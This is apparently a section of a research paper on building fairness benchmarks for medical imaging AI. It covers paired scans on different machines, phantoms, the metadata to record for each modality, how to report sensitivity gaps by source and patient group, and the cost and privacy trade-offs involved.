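All these numbers refer to patients, not images. If every patient has three images and the errors on those images have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is twice what it would be for the same number of independent images. A cell with 246 images from 82 patients would then be about as informative as 123 independent images.

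### Imaging the same patient or object twice

Paired acquisition means imaging the same patient or object under two conditions, so that only the acquisition changes.

Imaging the same patients on both machines also requires fewer patients. Suppose doctors image 246 patients who have the disease on two machines. The model detects the disease only on the first machine in 20 patients and only on the second in 5. Sensitivity differs by 15 / 246, or 6.1 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. With separate patients on each machine, the margin would be about 7 points, and matching the paired design's margin would take more than three times as many patients per machine.

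Phantoms allow the most repetition, and Amirian and colleagues point out that using them avoids exposing patients to radiation. To choose realistic settings for their CT phantom, they surveyed 21 scanners at nine Swiss centres and based a common protocol on the average. A common protocol is the right choice for isolating the scanner's effect. To measure the difference present in patients' scans, researchers should also scan the phantom with each hospital's routine settings.

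The team reconstructed each of the 649 scans in two or three ways, which yielded 1,378 image series. Patient scans can also be reconstructed more than once. *RA-CMF* (Apurba, Selim and Chen, 2026) used pairs of chest CT images, reconstructed from the same scan with different kernels, to train a network to turn one version into the other. A benchmark could use such pairs to check whether a diagnosis changes when only the kernel does. This requires no extra radiation, but the hospital has to save both versions or keep the scanner's raw data long enough to make the second.

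The designs for the other modalities in the table are proposals.

| Modality | Feasible pairs | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CT | A phantom on every scanner; two reconstructions of one patient's scan | A second scan would expose the patient to more radiation |
| Chest X-ray | A phantom on every machine; two versions of one exposure with different processing | Extra exposures need a medical reason |
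| Mammography | A phantom on every machine; two versions of one exposure with different processing | Another examination means more radiation and another compression |
| Breast ultrasound | One lump imaged by the same operator on two scanners | The angle and pressure are never identical, and the patient must agree to a longer visit |
| Dermatoscopy | One lesion under several dermatoscopes at the same visit | The patient must consent, and the photographs must come before any biopsy |

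Dermatoscopy is the best place to start because taking five photographs instead of one is harmless and adds little time. The device could also matter for both skin tone and diagnosis. If every clinic also photographed a card with known colours, researchers could separate lighting from skin colour.

Pairing can measure the effect of a machine but not the effect of belonging to a patient group, since nobody can image the same person as a member of two groups. It can also show whether changing the machine harms one group more than another, if enough people from each group take part. A phantom based on one body can't show this. Researchers would need phantoms based on several bodies, which still wouldn't reproduce how a disease varies between people.

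### What to record in each modality

The CLAIM reporting checklist already includes several of the technical settings below. The full lists and the choice of what to match are inferred from known differences between datasets.

| Modality | Record for every image | Match between groups, or compare separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray | Department, machine, detector, voltage, exposure, image processing, tubes and drains | View, bedside or standard examination, treated or untreated disease |
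| CT | Scanner, voltage, dose, slice thickness, kernel, contrast agent, export window | Screening or symptoms, kernel, slice thickness, contrast agent |
| Breast ultrasound | Scanner, probe, frequency, gain, depth, operator, callipers and text | Scanner and probe, normal breast or lump, how the operator chose the frame |
| Mammography | Film or digital, machine, processing software, view, side, compression, breast density | Screening or diagnostic examination, density, diseased or opposite breast |
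| Dermatoscopy | Dermatoscope, camera, polarisation, lighting, magnification, crop, ink, rulers | Body site, reason for biopsy, type of lesion |

In dermatoscopy, someone should also measure skin tone on the patient with an instrument instead of estimating it from the photograph.

Recording the source could also help explain groups that researchers find by other means. Masroor and colleagues argue that training on ever smaller demographic groups fails for lack of data. They instead used an algorithm to sort the HAM10000 images into seven clusters by appearance, with malignancy rates from 0% to 66%. Training the best method to perform evenly across clusters, rather than across demographic groups, lowered the average AUC gap between demographic groups from 0.082 to 0.067 over the whole benchmark.

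The clusters matched sex and age poorly, which the researchers take as a sign that the clusters reflect visual structure. They did not check whether the clusters matched the clinic or camera. Because HAM10000's images have mixed origins, differences between clinics or cameras are a plausible explanation for the clusters, and a benchmark with source labels could test it.

### What to report

The main result should be a table of sources and groups, not a single fairness score. The invented example below shows sensitivity with 95% intervals.

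| Source | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap, group 1 minus group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 221 of 246, 90% (85–93%) | 209 of 246, 85% (80–89%) | 5 points (−1 to 11) |
| B | 172 of 246, 70% (64–75%) | 40 of 50, 80% (67–89%) | −10 points (−23 to 2) |
| C | 197 of 246, 80% (75–85%) | No patients | Cannot be estimated |

The table has to include hospital C and leave its group 2 cell empty. Filling the cell with a model-based estimate or omitting the hospital would hide that the model's performance for group 2 there is unknown. The table should also report the gap at each source before any average, because the two gaps here point in opposite directions and neither is clearly different from zero.

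The simple margin formula fails in small cells. If a model detects all 10 ill patients in a cell, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative used for the individual cells in the table, runs from 72% to 100%.

Researchers should report specificity in a separate table. They should also report the AUC within each source and the gap in the natural set, along with its within-source and composition parts. The source-only score should appear beside the model's score. In the natural set, the source-only score may be well above 0.5 because diseases are more common at some hospitals. In the matched set, the hospital's name scores 0.5 by construction, so a higher score from image size or texture means that some imbalance remains within hospitals.

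Existing standards such as CLAIM cover part of this. Under STANDING Together, a set of consensus recommendations for health datasets, curators should describe who is in a dataset and which groups are missing, and users should check how a model performs in the groups that matter. Both standards make confounding easier to notice. But a paper could document that all its cancers came from one hospital and all its healthy patients from another, and the benchmark would still be useless for separating the two effects. Documentation doesn't test whether someone can predict the label from the file, as Toufah and colleagues note, so the design and controls have to do that.

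### Cost, privacy and artificial disease rates

The strongest practical objection is the amount of work required. If two readers each spent a minute on every patient in a matched set of 3,936 diseased and 3,936 healthy patients, relabelling would take about 260 hours, before a third reader settled any disagreements. Finding the patients could be harder. If a group makes up 5% of a hospital's patients and 6% of the group has the disease, the hospital needs records of about 82,000 patients to find 246 diseased patients from that group.

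Only the test sets need the full design, so developers can keep training on whatever data they have. Using two groups instead of four halves the number of patients needed, and is better than keeping four groups with too few patients in each. Chest X-ray is the obvious first modality because CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR already record race and contain many patients with common findings, although both datasets come from American hospitals. The source-only controls take very little time. Toufah and colleagues read the image sizes of 10,229 files in about four minutes.

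Releasing detailed metadata puts privacy at risk, since a record that combines a rare disease with race, age, hospital and scanner could identify someone. Curators can release age bands and scanner models instead of birth dates and serial numbers. Alternatively, each hospital can keep its images, run the model locally and return only the counts for each cell. In that case, the hospital must also run the duplicate search and the source-only controls, because outsiders can't. If a cell is too small to publish safely, the table should mark it as withheld rather than empty.

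Small cells are a harder problem because some groups are so rare that no affordable benchmark will have 246 diseased patients at each of four hospitals. Merging them into a category such as "non-white" narrows the interval but changes what is being measured, since the merged groups may have different gaps. A statistical model can combine information across hospitals, but only by assuming that their gaps are similar. Reporting such an estimate is reasonable if the raw counts appear beside it.

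The last objection is that no clinic has the disease rate of a matched set. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% is right in 89% of its positive calls when half the patients are ill, but in only 30% when 5% are ill. Researchers should therefore measure the reliability of positive calls and the accuracy of predicted probabilities on the natural set. Sensitivity and specificity within a cell do not depend on how many ill and healthy patients the curator chose, as long as the curator sampled each at random from that group at that hospital. If the curator picked only the clearest cases, the matched set would make models look better than they are.
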